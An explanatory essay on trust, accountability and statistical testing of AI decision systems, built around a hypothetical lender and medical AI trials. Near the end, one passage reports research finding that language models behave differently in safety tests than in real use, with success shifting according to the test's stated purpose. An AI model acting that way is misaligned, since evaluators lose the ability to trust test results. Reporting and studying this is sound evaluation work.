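# Can people meaningfully trust AI decision systems? Evidence on human review, security and accountability

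## What it means to trust an AI decision system

An AI decision system consists of machine-learning software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions, and the people and rules around that software. Banks use such systems to sort loan applications, hospitals to read scans, employers to rank candidates, and welfare offices to choose which families to visit. Machine-learning software derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so the staff who use it often cannot say why it produced a given answer.

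The people and rules belong in the definition because software alone rarely determines what happens to anyone. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, also treat AI as spread across an institution, and they apply the word "trustworthy" only to systems that inform decisions about who qualifies for a benefit or burden.

AI decision systems are usually used in one of three ways. The system may decide alone, with nobody reviewing the individual case. It may recommend a decision, which a person then approves or changes. Or it may act while a person monitors it and can step in, as with a self-driving car or a software agent that operates a computer. One tool can mix these. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, describe the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of pieces of data to score phone calls that report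 possible child mistreatment. If the score reaches a set threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a call screener decides whether to investigate, using the score alongside other information.

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to recommend approval or refusal for 10,000 loan applications a month, and a loan officer confirms or changes each recommendation. The system is wrong in 5% of cases, or 500 a month. It wrongly recommends refusing 250 applications and approving another 250. A real lender would have to work hard to learn its error rate, but this example assumes one to show how each safeguard affects the 500 errors.

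Three parties may trust this arrangement, and they stand to lose different things. The loan officer is the reviewer, the person assigned to check the system's outputs and able to change them, and risks signing off on a mistake. The lender depends on both the software and the officer. It will eventually notice the money it loses on a wrong approval, but it may never notice the small profit it loses on a wrong refusal. The third party is the applicant, who never chose the system and who, if wrongly refused, loses the house or van the loan was for. Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust* that people who delegate nothing to AI are still vulnerable to it.

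These parties are easy to confuse, and confusing them does harm. Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) distinguishes a doctor's trust in a diagnostic system from a patient's trust in the doctor and system as a pair. These two kinds of trust can conflict. The pair is dependable partly because the doctor sometimes doubts the system, so for the public to trust AI, it must trust some of its users not to trust it fully. If the lender's staff reported complete confidence in the software in a survey, that would be a bad sign for applicants.

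### Baier's distinction and Ryan's argument

Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever you think of it. A loan officer who thinks the software is mediocre but confirms its recommendations because the queue is long relies on it as much as an enthusiast does. People also rely on microwaves, tides and ticket sellers in this sense. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, and they have argued for forty years about what else it requires.

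Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of the argument by distinguishing trust, which depends on another person's good will, from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any concern for them. Similarly, after someone has poisoned food in a shop, shoppers who no longer trust the people around them can still buy food there because they rely on new security guards to deter poisoners. For Baier, people who trust someone accept that this person could harm them through ill will or indifference, but don't expect it. They also entrust the person with something they value and leave them some discretion in looking after it. Normal people can pick up the limits of that discretion,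 such as that a babysitter should not repaint the nursery purple, even as a kindness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects objections to the view that trusting people means relying on their good will. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, so good will may not be necessary. Relying on good will also doesn't seem to be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Other accounts replace good will with a moral commitment or an interest in keeping the relationship going. Almost all of them still describe something that a person has and a credit-scoring model lacks.

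Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. His account of trust has five components. The person trusting is confident that the other will do the thing, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they fail. The person may also feel betrayed by a failure, and supposes that the other acts from good will or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it cannot feel moved by someone's dependence on it and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. AI easily meets a thinner "rational" account, on which trusting is just predicting that the other will perform, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. For example, if an employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions, they can predict his conduct well enough. They would be disappointed if it changed, but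 not betrayed, because they never trusted him.

Ryan uses betrayal as the test of trust. A computer that won't start or a lift that is out of order disappoints its users but doesn't betray them. Ryan also discusses Herman Tavani's thought experiment about a future car with a robot chauffeur. The owner tells it to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, and it refuses. Tavani imagines feeling let down, but grants that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal when its programming gave it no other option.

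Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches the same conclusion by considering what trust is for. Telling a trustworthy friend "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to follow through, but telling a recommendation algorithm the same thing does not improve its recommendations. Blame may also change how the friend behaves next time, but it has no effect on a navigation app.

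Both writers care about this distinction because it affects who is held responsible. Ryan argues that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision software, the manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy, and that calling the car "trustworthy" invites that excuse. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The lender's model is narrow AI, but an agent built on a general-purpose language model is not. Whether the argument covers such an agent depends on whether the model can care about anyone or answer for what it does, which is much harder to settle than it is for a credit-scoring model.

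The most direct objection to the view that trust requires the possibility of betrayal appeals to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust their neighbour's, which is a wreck and has not passed a safety test in years. *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2024) argues that if the view is right, everyone who talks this way is mistaken, and the philosophers who hold it must explain the mistake. This is fair evidence about how people use the word "trust", but the driver's reasons are a good brand, regular maintenance and a passed test. These are all reasons for relying on a car, and Ryan would accept every one of them.

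A subtler reply is that machines can have obligations without having feelings. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's version, in which trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Those functions come from what its designers intended and from its history of successful performance. On this view, the machine equivalent of betrayal is failing to do what the machine is for, so it is useful to ask any vendor for a stated purpose and a record measured against it. The account leaves a gap, though, because a lending system designed to steer anxious applicants into expensive loans could serve that purpose very well for years. The lender could then call it trustworthy, even though the applicants would not.

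### Reliability, monitoring and the institution

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, surveyed the debate and found that everyone who defends trust in AI requires the system to be reliable in some form. The disagreement is about how to establish reliability and what else trust requires.

One way to establish that a system is trustworthy is transparency, which means looking inside the model. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that measures how strongly each input influences a result. In one case, a model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income despite his large capital gains. The method traced the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin. Such information would be useful to a refused borrower. But the explaining tool is also software, and it may contain errors or be biased towards the bank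 that commissioned it. Checking it takes another tool, which would also need checking, and this process has no natural stopping point.

Durán's own alternative, developed with Nico Formanek, is called computational reliabilism. On this view, people can judge whether a system is reliable without examining its inner workings. The evidence can come from technical testing, from the scientific knowledge that went into the system, or from scrutiny by a community of experts, much as a new drug goes through trials and public argument before doctors prescribe it. A process counts as reliable if it gives sound outputs more often than not.

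On this view, an error is never a betrayal, because some errors are expected. The weakness of the view is that the lender's system, which is right 95% of the time, counts as reliable whatever happens to the 250 people it wrongly turns down. Durán and Pozzi raise the same worry using the example of a cancer patient whom a generally reliable system declares healthy. They add that an assessor seldom has all the relevant indicators, so the few available are given too much weight.

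They also give the example of two researchers who reported in 2016 that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy, using features such as the curvature of the mouth. No court could decently sentence a person on that basis. The accuracy is the same as the invented lender's, but it doesn't show whether the decision rests on grounds that anyone may properly use.

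Dorsch and Deroy accept that AI cannot be morally trustworthy and conclude that it does not need to be. They argue that users need a good indication of how reliable the system is, so that they can decide how much to rely on it. By reliability they mean consistent competence, including in cases that did not arise but could have. Child-welfare screeners lost confidence in their tool when a second run changed the score although nothing in the inputs had obviously changed. An average accuracy figure might not reveal a fault like that. The proposal is more useful to the loan officer, who can look harder at a doubtful recommendation, than to the applicant, who does not decide how much to rely on the system.

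A different reply keeps the word "trust" and defines it by behaviour, as relying on something without monitoring it. Ferrario and Loi distinguish three forms. Simple trust is readiness to rely on a system unmonitored, with no belief about its merits. Reflective trust is the belief that it is trustworthy, which a person can hold while still checking every output. Paradigmatic trust combines the two. In a later paper, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) treats trust as a quantity that belongs to every act of reliance and rises as monitoring falls and as the user's confidence in a good result grows. In the paper's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to read X-rays. He accepts its correct readings and rejects its wrong ones, as his colleagues do, but to do so he rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors and has an engineer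 build him a special interface. Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but he trusts it less.

Organisations find this kind of trust attractive because it saves time. If the lender's officers spent six minutes on each application, 10,000 applications a month would take 1,000 hours. At twenty seconds each, they would take about 56 hours. The risk is that a bad recommendation passes unexamined, and the idea of betrayal does not apply here either. The relevant evidence is whatever would justify checking less.

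Durán and Pozzi doubt that defining trust as "reliance without monitoring" answers Ryan's objection. People rely on many things they never check, so it is unclear why giving up checks should turn reliance into trust. Another problem is that the definition counts the overworked officer, who stops checking for lack of time, as trusting the system. Ferrario and Loi concede that simple trust can arise this way, and they class it as defective. The definition is therefore doubtful as an account of trust, but very useful as a description of something one can observe and time.

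Trust in Ferrario's sense also creates a problem for human review, because the reviewer's job is to monitor the system. A reviewer who trusts it completely has stopped doing that job. What remains is formal supervision, in which a person is assigned to approve outputs whether or not they examine them. In real review, a person examines the outputs, has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result, and does so when an output is wrong. The two can look identical from outside, including the reviewer's signature. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it, pushes reviewers from real review towards formal supervision.

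The remaining reply shifts the object of trust from the AI system to the people behind it. Durán and Pozzi attribute the simplest version to Margit Sutrop, who holds that when people talk about trusting AI, they are really talking about trusting the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Philip Nickel's version focuses more on the system itself. A doctor who hands some discretion to a diagnostic tool expects it to work as it should, but its makers have the duty to make it work. Durán and Pozzi object that systems that keep learning may behave in ways no engineer could foresee, so a user may feel wronged when no individual did wrong. Ryan answers that a company is responsible for the harm its product causes, even when the product doesn't behave as designed.

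On the institutional view, betrayal becomes possible again. Suppose the lender's managers learn that the software is refusing 250 sound applicants a month, and leave the settings alone because refusals cost the lender little. The managers have then betrayed those applicants, though the software has not. This view also changes what evidence to look for. Purves and colleagues ask for competence at the task, responsiveness to the morally important facts of the setting, and public evidence of both. Al would go further, denying that a hospital is trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to their patients' trust, even if the care is perfect. That seems too demanding for a lender, since few borrowers expect warmth from a bank. They expect it to correct its mistakes when it finds them.

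Baier proposed a sharper test, under which trust is morally sound only if it could survive each side's knowledge of what the other is relying on. If a husband counts on his wife's fear of him to keep her dutiful, her discovery of this will tend to destroy the arrangement, and it should. The lender may receive few complaints because applicants do not know that software recommended the refusal, or because they assume that the officer read the file. If the lender counts on this ignorance, it fails the test, however accurate its decisions are. Baier noted that the test suits relations between two parties better than whole networks. A lending system is a network that includes a vendor, managers, officers and applicants, but the test still works when applied to each relationship separately.

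This disagreement has limited importance for an assessor, because all sides agree that a system deserves confidence only if there is evidence that it performs. They disagree about who has failed when it does not. On that question, Ryan and the institutional view are the better guides, since only people and organisations can apologise, pay compensation or change their conduct for a reason. Trust can therefore mean accepting vulnerability to a system or institution in the expectation that it will do what one relies on it to do. This definition leaves open whether a machine is the kind of thing that can properly be trusted.

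### When trust is warranted

Durán and Pozzi distinguish trust, an attitude of the person trusting, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or thing trusted. They use the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without a medical qualification. Her patients presumably trusted her. People can also distrust a sound system or trust a bad one for years.

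Trust in a system should rise and fall with its trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A patient who had seen Alemi's forged papers might have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. The computer scientist Alon Jacovi and his colleagues, whose account Ferrario and Loi take up, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by making a system better or worse and checking whether users' trust changes too. Ferrario and Loi require justification as well as this causal link. In their example of trust without justification, a physician stops checking outputs because the software has a new screen showing summary statistics of its training data. The statistics are real, but they are not a good reason to stop checking.

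Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that the system is as good as people assume, and would fall if that evidence failed. Suppose the lender's error rate doubled overnight, from 500 wrong recommendations a month to 1,000. If the officers would not slow down and no manager would see the change in a report, their confidence was unwarranted even before the errors doubled, when the system was performing as they believed.

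Personal experience is a weak substitute for evidence here. Suppose an officer carefully checks twenty recommendations, finds them all correct and relaxes. If errors fall at random, a system that is wrong 5% of the time will produce such a run about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and one that is wrong 10% of the time will do so about 12% of the time. A clean run is therefore about three times as likely with the better system, which is some evidence of quality but not enough to justify an end to checking.

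The justification for trusting an AI system also expires. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats trustworthiness as relative to a time, so a belief about it is justified only if the process that formed the belief keeps up with changes in the system. For example, if a system has had three software updates since it was validated two years ago, the validation report is evidence about an earlier version.

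An organisation cannot get warranted trust by asking for it. *Before and beyond trust* (2021) makes this point about medical AI, using the example of care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' health records. People who doubt that they have good reasons to trust an organisation may treat its request for trust as a reason to withdraw, if they can. Loan applicants often can't, so it is even more important that someone else can hold the lender to account.

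### Accountability by its parts

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, meaning a person or group that can judge it and impose consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens and finds this relation in Magna Carta. The 1215 charter had the barons of England elect twenty-five of their number as the forum. Any four of these could bring an offence before the king and claim immediate redress. If he gave none, the twenty-five could enforce the charter by military force.

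Kun describes accountability for AI as a chain of steps. Someone delegates a task to a system. A forum asks for an explanation, the actor responds, and the two sides discuss the response. The forum then reaches a judgement and applies a sanction, and the system changes. Kun lists this change as a separate step because the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct, and punishment is only a means to that end. In practice, people tend to focus on the request for information and the response, and often skip the discussion. Kun considers the sanction essential: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

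The lender example shows how easy it is to have some of the parts without the rest. A refusal letter that lists three reasons is an explanation, but if complaints about it go to staff who cannot reopen the file, there is no forum that can judge the decision. If a regulator can publish criticism but cannot fine the lender or order a correction, the only consequence of its judgement is embarrassment, which some firms tolerate easily.

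The actor held accountable has to be whoever could have changed the outcome, and for most of the 500 errors that is the lender. Kun sometimes describes the AI as the agent, with a responsible party to answer for it. The responsible party is the important part of that description, because software can be changed by an update but not motivated by a penalty. The loan officer is a named person who signed the file, but an officer who had twenty seconds per application and no real authority to disagree is a poor choice, because the people who set those conditions would not have to answer for them.

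Accountability and trust are in some tension. Baier would say that someone who relies only on another's fear of punishment has stopped trusting, and Ferrario and Loi recall Onora O'Neill's warning, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter controls can damage it. The tension is mild for a loan applicant, a stranger who cannot verify the lender's good will, because a credible sanction gives the applicant something else to rely on. Baier herself allowed that trust and reliance on self-interest can mix, as when a customer counts on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep the food safe and also trusts the shopkeeper not to want anyone poisoned.

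### The questions an assessor must answer

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, knowing how well officers catch errors is of little use if an outsider can alter the recommendations before the officers see them.

1. Who relies on the system, for what, and what counts as a wrong decision? At the lender, a wrong refusal and a wrong approval harm different people.
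2. Are the decisions good enough to rely on, judged also from the side of those who bear the errors?
3. Can anyone tamper with the system, or with the information that goes into it?
4. When the system is wrong, how often do reviewers correct it, and how often do they spoil a decision that was right?
5. Do reviewers have the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result, and do they keep them when the system is an agent that asks for approval many times a day?
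6. Does the human part of the arrangement satisfy the law, which has its own tests of human involvement?
7. Has anyone outside the team that runs the system examined it, against what criteria, and what did the examination prove?
8. Can a person whom the system has wronged find out what happened, have someone with power look again, and obtain a correction or compensation?

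## Testing whether the system's decisions are good enough to rely on

A test of an AI decision system starts with a written definition of a wrong decision. For loans, there are at least two possible definitions. An approval could count as wrong if the borrower defaulted, or a recommendation could count as wrong if experienced underwriters, reading the whole file, would have decided otherwise. The two often disagree. Approving a borrower with a steady job may be reasonable, for example, even if the borrower loses that job a month later and defaults. The outcome also needs defining. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, an online company that made small loans in Spain, and counted a loan as bad once the customer had fallen behind for at least three months in a row. With a cut-off of one month, more of the same approvals would have counted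 as errors.

The assessor also needs to know what each kind of error costs. For their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, a wrong approval costs it about $155 and a wrong refusal about $65 in lost interest. With those figures, the lender profits on average from approving anyone whose chance of default is below about 30%. This calculation leaves out the applicant's losses, including debt that someone can't repay after a wrong approval. The assessor should ask for these losses in writing next to the lender's own, because any change in the approval threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

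### Drawing and checking a sample

The cases to test are the system's own. A vendor's test set describes some other lender's applicants, and a file of complaints covers only the people who complained. The lender should draw, say, 300 applications at random from the month's 10,000 and note what the software recommended before any officer changed it. (How well officers and software do together is a separate measurement.)

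Two senior underwriters then decide each of the 300 cases without seeing the recommendation. This is necessary because people tend to go along with a recommendation they have seen, which is known as automation bias. If the lender used decisions its officers had already confirmed as the correct answers, it would largely be comparing the software with itself. Using two underwriters also shows how reliable the standard is. If they disagree with each other on 12 of the 300 cases (4%), a 5% error rate for the software is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences of opinion.

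Suppose they settle on 15 wrong recommendations. The best single estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 300 files would have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a small sample, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With n cases, an observed error rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

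(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 errors in 300 files, the interval runs from about 3% to 8%, or roughly 300 to 800 wrong recommendations a month. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many files. For example, 60 errors in 1,200 files would give 3.9% to 6.4%.

The simpler textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 2.5% to 7.5%. That is close enough, but the method fails when errors are rare or the sample is small. If the 300 files contained no errors, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, even though 300 correct files can't prove that the software is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the Wilson formula for this reason, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for pass/fail results after comparing several methods on simulated and real data. Both papers are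 about testing language models, but the arithmetic is the same for loans.

Testers should count serious errors separately. Suppose the lender defines a serious error as refusing someone because of another person's records, and the underwriters find none in 300 files. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would still contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). So 1% is roughly the highest rate that remains plausible, which at this lender would be 100 people a month. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate this limit when a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of cases. A vendor's statement that testers found no serious errors means very little unless it includes the number of cases checked.

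### Errors by type and by group

Suppose the lender approves 7,000 applications a month and refuses 3,000, and 250 decisions in each group are wrong. The system is 95% accurate overall, but 3.6% of approvals and 8.3% of refusals are wrong. A refused applicant who is told only the overall accuracy would underestimate the chance that the refusal was a mistake.

Breaking results down by group is harder because the samples are smaller. If a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, about 30 of the 300 files will be theirs. Three errors among those 30 would be a rate of 10%, double the overall figure, but the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 26%. The group's true error rate could therefore be anywhere from below the overall rate to about five times that rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which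 a classifier finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%, so the classifier might be missing more than a quarter of positive cases.

Reviewers can draw extra files from small groups, then give those files proportionately less weight when calculating the overall rate. Without the extra files, a finding of "no significant difference between groups" may only mean that reviewers checked too few files to detect one.

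### Calibration

Many systems attach a probability to each recommendation. These probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, about one in ten borrowers given a 10% risk of default should default. To check this, a tester groups past loans by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its loans that defaulted.

An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. If software is right 95% of the time but reports 99% confidence in every case, it is wrong five times as often as its reported confidence implies. This matters if officers use the confidence figure to decide which files to open, because they will skip the mistakes reported with high confidence.

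A risk score can also be well calibrated for most people but not for some groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year loans that a large US online platform made in 2019 with no human involvement in approval or pricing. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same information, which excluded race and gender. The substitute's predictions closely matched the actual defaults of White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Consistent with this, the platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to the other three groups. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, so women, on average, paid more than their risk justified.

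A substitute model may differ from the real one, so Coots and colleagues also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. An outsider such as a regulator could run this second check with only interest rates, repayment records and some estimate of each borrower's group. The platform had inferred race and gender, largely from names, because US law bars lenders from collecting them for such loans. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the predictions, but US fair-lending law also bars lenders from making that correction.

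The comparison of profits covers only people who got a loan, which is a larger gap that Coots and colleagues acknowledge. If the platform had turned away good applicants from one group at random, the profits on its remaining loans would still have looked fair.

### Applicants who never got the loan

Wrong refusals are hard to count because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision being tested determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released.

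Repayment records can leave a lender very uncertain about the default rate across all applicants, because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the US lender LendingClub, in which 53,367 loans have a known outcome and 16% of those defaulted. The company rejected another 337,277 applications. The default rate across all applicants would have been about 2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and about 89% if none would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records alone can't rule them out.

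Testing only on approved applicants therefore distorts the results, usually making the system look better than it is. Monedo was unusual in being able to check this, because it had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. In their simulation, a test on approved applicants predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The distortion can also affect comparisons between groups. In the consumer-lending data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of all applications but only 19.7% of the funded ones, so a test on funded loans underrepresents them.

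The underwriters who reviewed the 300 files can't fill this gap. They can usefully show that the software misread a payslip or broke the lender's own rules, but they can't show that the applicant would have repaid.

Random approval is the most convincing remedy, but it is expensive. If the lender made loans to 100 randomly chosen applicants it had refused, and one refusal in twelve was wrong, about 8 would repay and 92 would default. At the micro-loan prices above, the lender would lose nearly $14,000. It could then estimate that between 4% and 15% of its refusals were wrong. The experiment would also leave about 92 people with debts they could not pay, which is a serious objection to doing it at scale. The lender could restrict it to small loans, or to applicants who only just missed the threshold, but the second option would reveal nothing about the people it refuses most firmly.

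A cheaper approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues treat each refused applicant's existing risk score as a first estimate of the chance of default and use it to draw a random outcome for that applicant. They measure the model's accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together, repeat the process many times and average the results. To test the method, they compared its estimates with the model's real performance on Monedo's random approvals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Testing on accepted applicants alone missed the true AUC by about 0.12, a large error on that scale. The new method missed by about 0.01.

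That result is impressive, but it comes from one company with a fully automated approval process. In simulations where staff overrode the scorecard for reasons missing from the data, the estimates got worse, though they were still better than those that ignored refused applicants. The lender must also keep data on people it turned away, which raises a privacy question. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted is a shortcut to avoid. It performed worst of the ten methods Kozodoi and colleagues used to train a model.

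Other remedies work only if the lender happens to make decisions in a particular way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on differences between loan officers. If applications reach officers at random and some officers are more lenient, the loans they approve show how applicants whom stricter officers would refuse tend to repay. Software that applies one threshold to everybody removes this variation. Statisticians have also looked for a "shadow variable", a fact about applicants that predicts repayment but did not affect the lender's decision once the other facts and the repayment outcome are taken into account. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either, because a lender that is good at its job already uses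 whatever predicts repayment.

If a lender has neither approved any applicants at random nor made a defensible estimate of its rate of wrong refusals, the assessor should record that rate as unknown, even if the lender's default figures look good.

### Accuracy and benefit

Doctors can often check whether a test was wrong to clear someone by following up the people it cleared, whereas lenders don't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. In breast screening, for example, a cancer that appears between two screening rounds, after screening found nothing, is called an interval cancer, and it can reveal that screening missed something.

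*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI helped detect more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms.

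The main question was whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that the rate with AI should be no more than 20% higher, and the result met that standard. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Still, this is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the study involved women and radiologists in a working screening programme, compared the results with what would have happened without AI, and counted the cancers that screening missed.

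A UK trial of an AI stethoscope shows how an accurate device can fail to help. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and its software looks for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. Earlier results were good. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review, describes a study of 2,960 US adults in which an AI stethoscope had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a weakly pumping heart. When it cleared a patient, it was right 98% of the time. (That second figure is less impressive than it sounds. If only a few patients have the condition, a device that cleared everybody would also be right nearly every time.)

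Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, to receive the stethoscope or carry on as usual. They counted every new diagnosis of heart failure in each group, whether or not anyone had used the stethoscope on the patient. After a year, they found no detectable difference between the groups. The rate of new diagnoses in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02.

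Low use is the most likely explanation. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with about 702,000 patients, or fewer than two per 100 patients. Many doctors used the device inconsistently, according to a news report from Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial (Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*). In some practices, use declined over time because the device added steps to the appointment and connected poorly with patient records.

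Medcalf also reports that patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who were not. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to TRICORDER's design paper, clinicians chose when to use the stethoscope, and doctors are more likely to use one when a patient is short of breath. Some of the difference must come from which patients were examined, and the trial cannot show how much.

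The lender can use the same design as these trials. For three months, it could randomly assign half its applications to officers who see the software's recommendation and half to officers who don't, then compare defaults, refusals and time spent. This would show whether the system improves decisions, which can't be judged from its error rate alone. If officers working alone would have made mistakes in 4% of cases, a system with a 5% error rate has made decisions worse.

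### When a good result stops applying

A test result can go out of date when the applicants change, as well as when the software is updated. This is a particular problem for loans because their outcomes arrive so late. A lender that waits for three-year loans to finish is always testing decisions made three years ago, perhaps before a recession or an advertising campaign that brought in much younger applicants. Engineers call the gradual loss of accuracy that can follow such changes "drift".

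Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that ordinary use can hide this kind of decline. Each uneventful week encourages people to rely on the system a little more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. They call the resulting gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". The paper reports no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and the loan officer who relaxed after twenty correct recommendations made the same mistake.

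The lender should therefore repeat its sample, perhaps monthly, and know how large a change each sample can detect. If the error rate doubled to 10%, a new sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors instead of 15, and the lender would probably notice. A rise from 5% to 6.5% would usually be hard to tell from chance, though it would mean 150 more wrong recommendations every month. Combining several months of samples makes slow changes like this one easier to detect.

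Some warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of applications refused or in applicants' ages and incomes, are quicker and cheaper to detect because they don't require repayment data. The lender can also check for unannounced updates by the vendor by running the same set of old applications through the system every week. If the recommendations change, somebody has probably altered the software, and the lender should draw a new sample. A language model's recommendations can vary between runs even without an update, so the lender should run each application several times and compare the pattern of results from week to week.

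Systems built on language models pose a further difficulty because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. The tests involved long tasks in which the model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A test can therefore understate or overstate a model's safety, and the direction may depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

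Checking the decisions a system makes in real use also has limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. But a random sample of real cases, drawn after the system has handled them, gives a model much less evidence that it is being tested than exercises written as tests do.

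## Checking whether the system can be tampered with

A random sample of real cases shows how a system performs when almost nobody is trying to fool it, but attackers choose what they submit. Suppose one combination of entries on the loan form makes the lender's software recommend approval for anyone, and it turns up by chance in one application in a million. At 10,000 applications a month, the lender would see it about once in eight years. Its measured error rate would stay at 5%, even though someone who knew the combination could use it every time or sell it.

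Attackers can also keep trying. If a trick works 1% of the time, a fraudster who submits 100 applications has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

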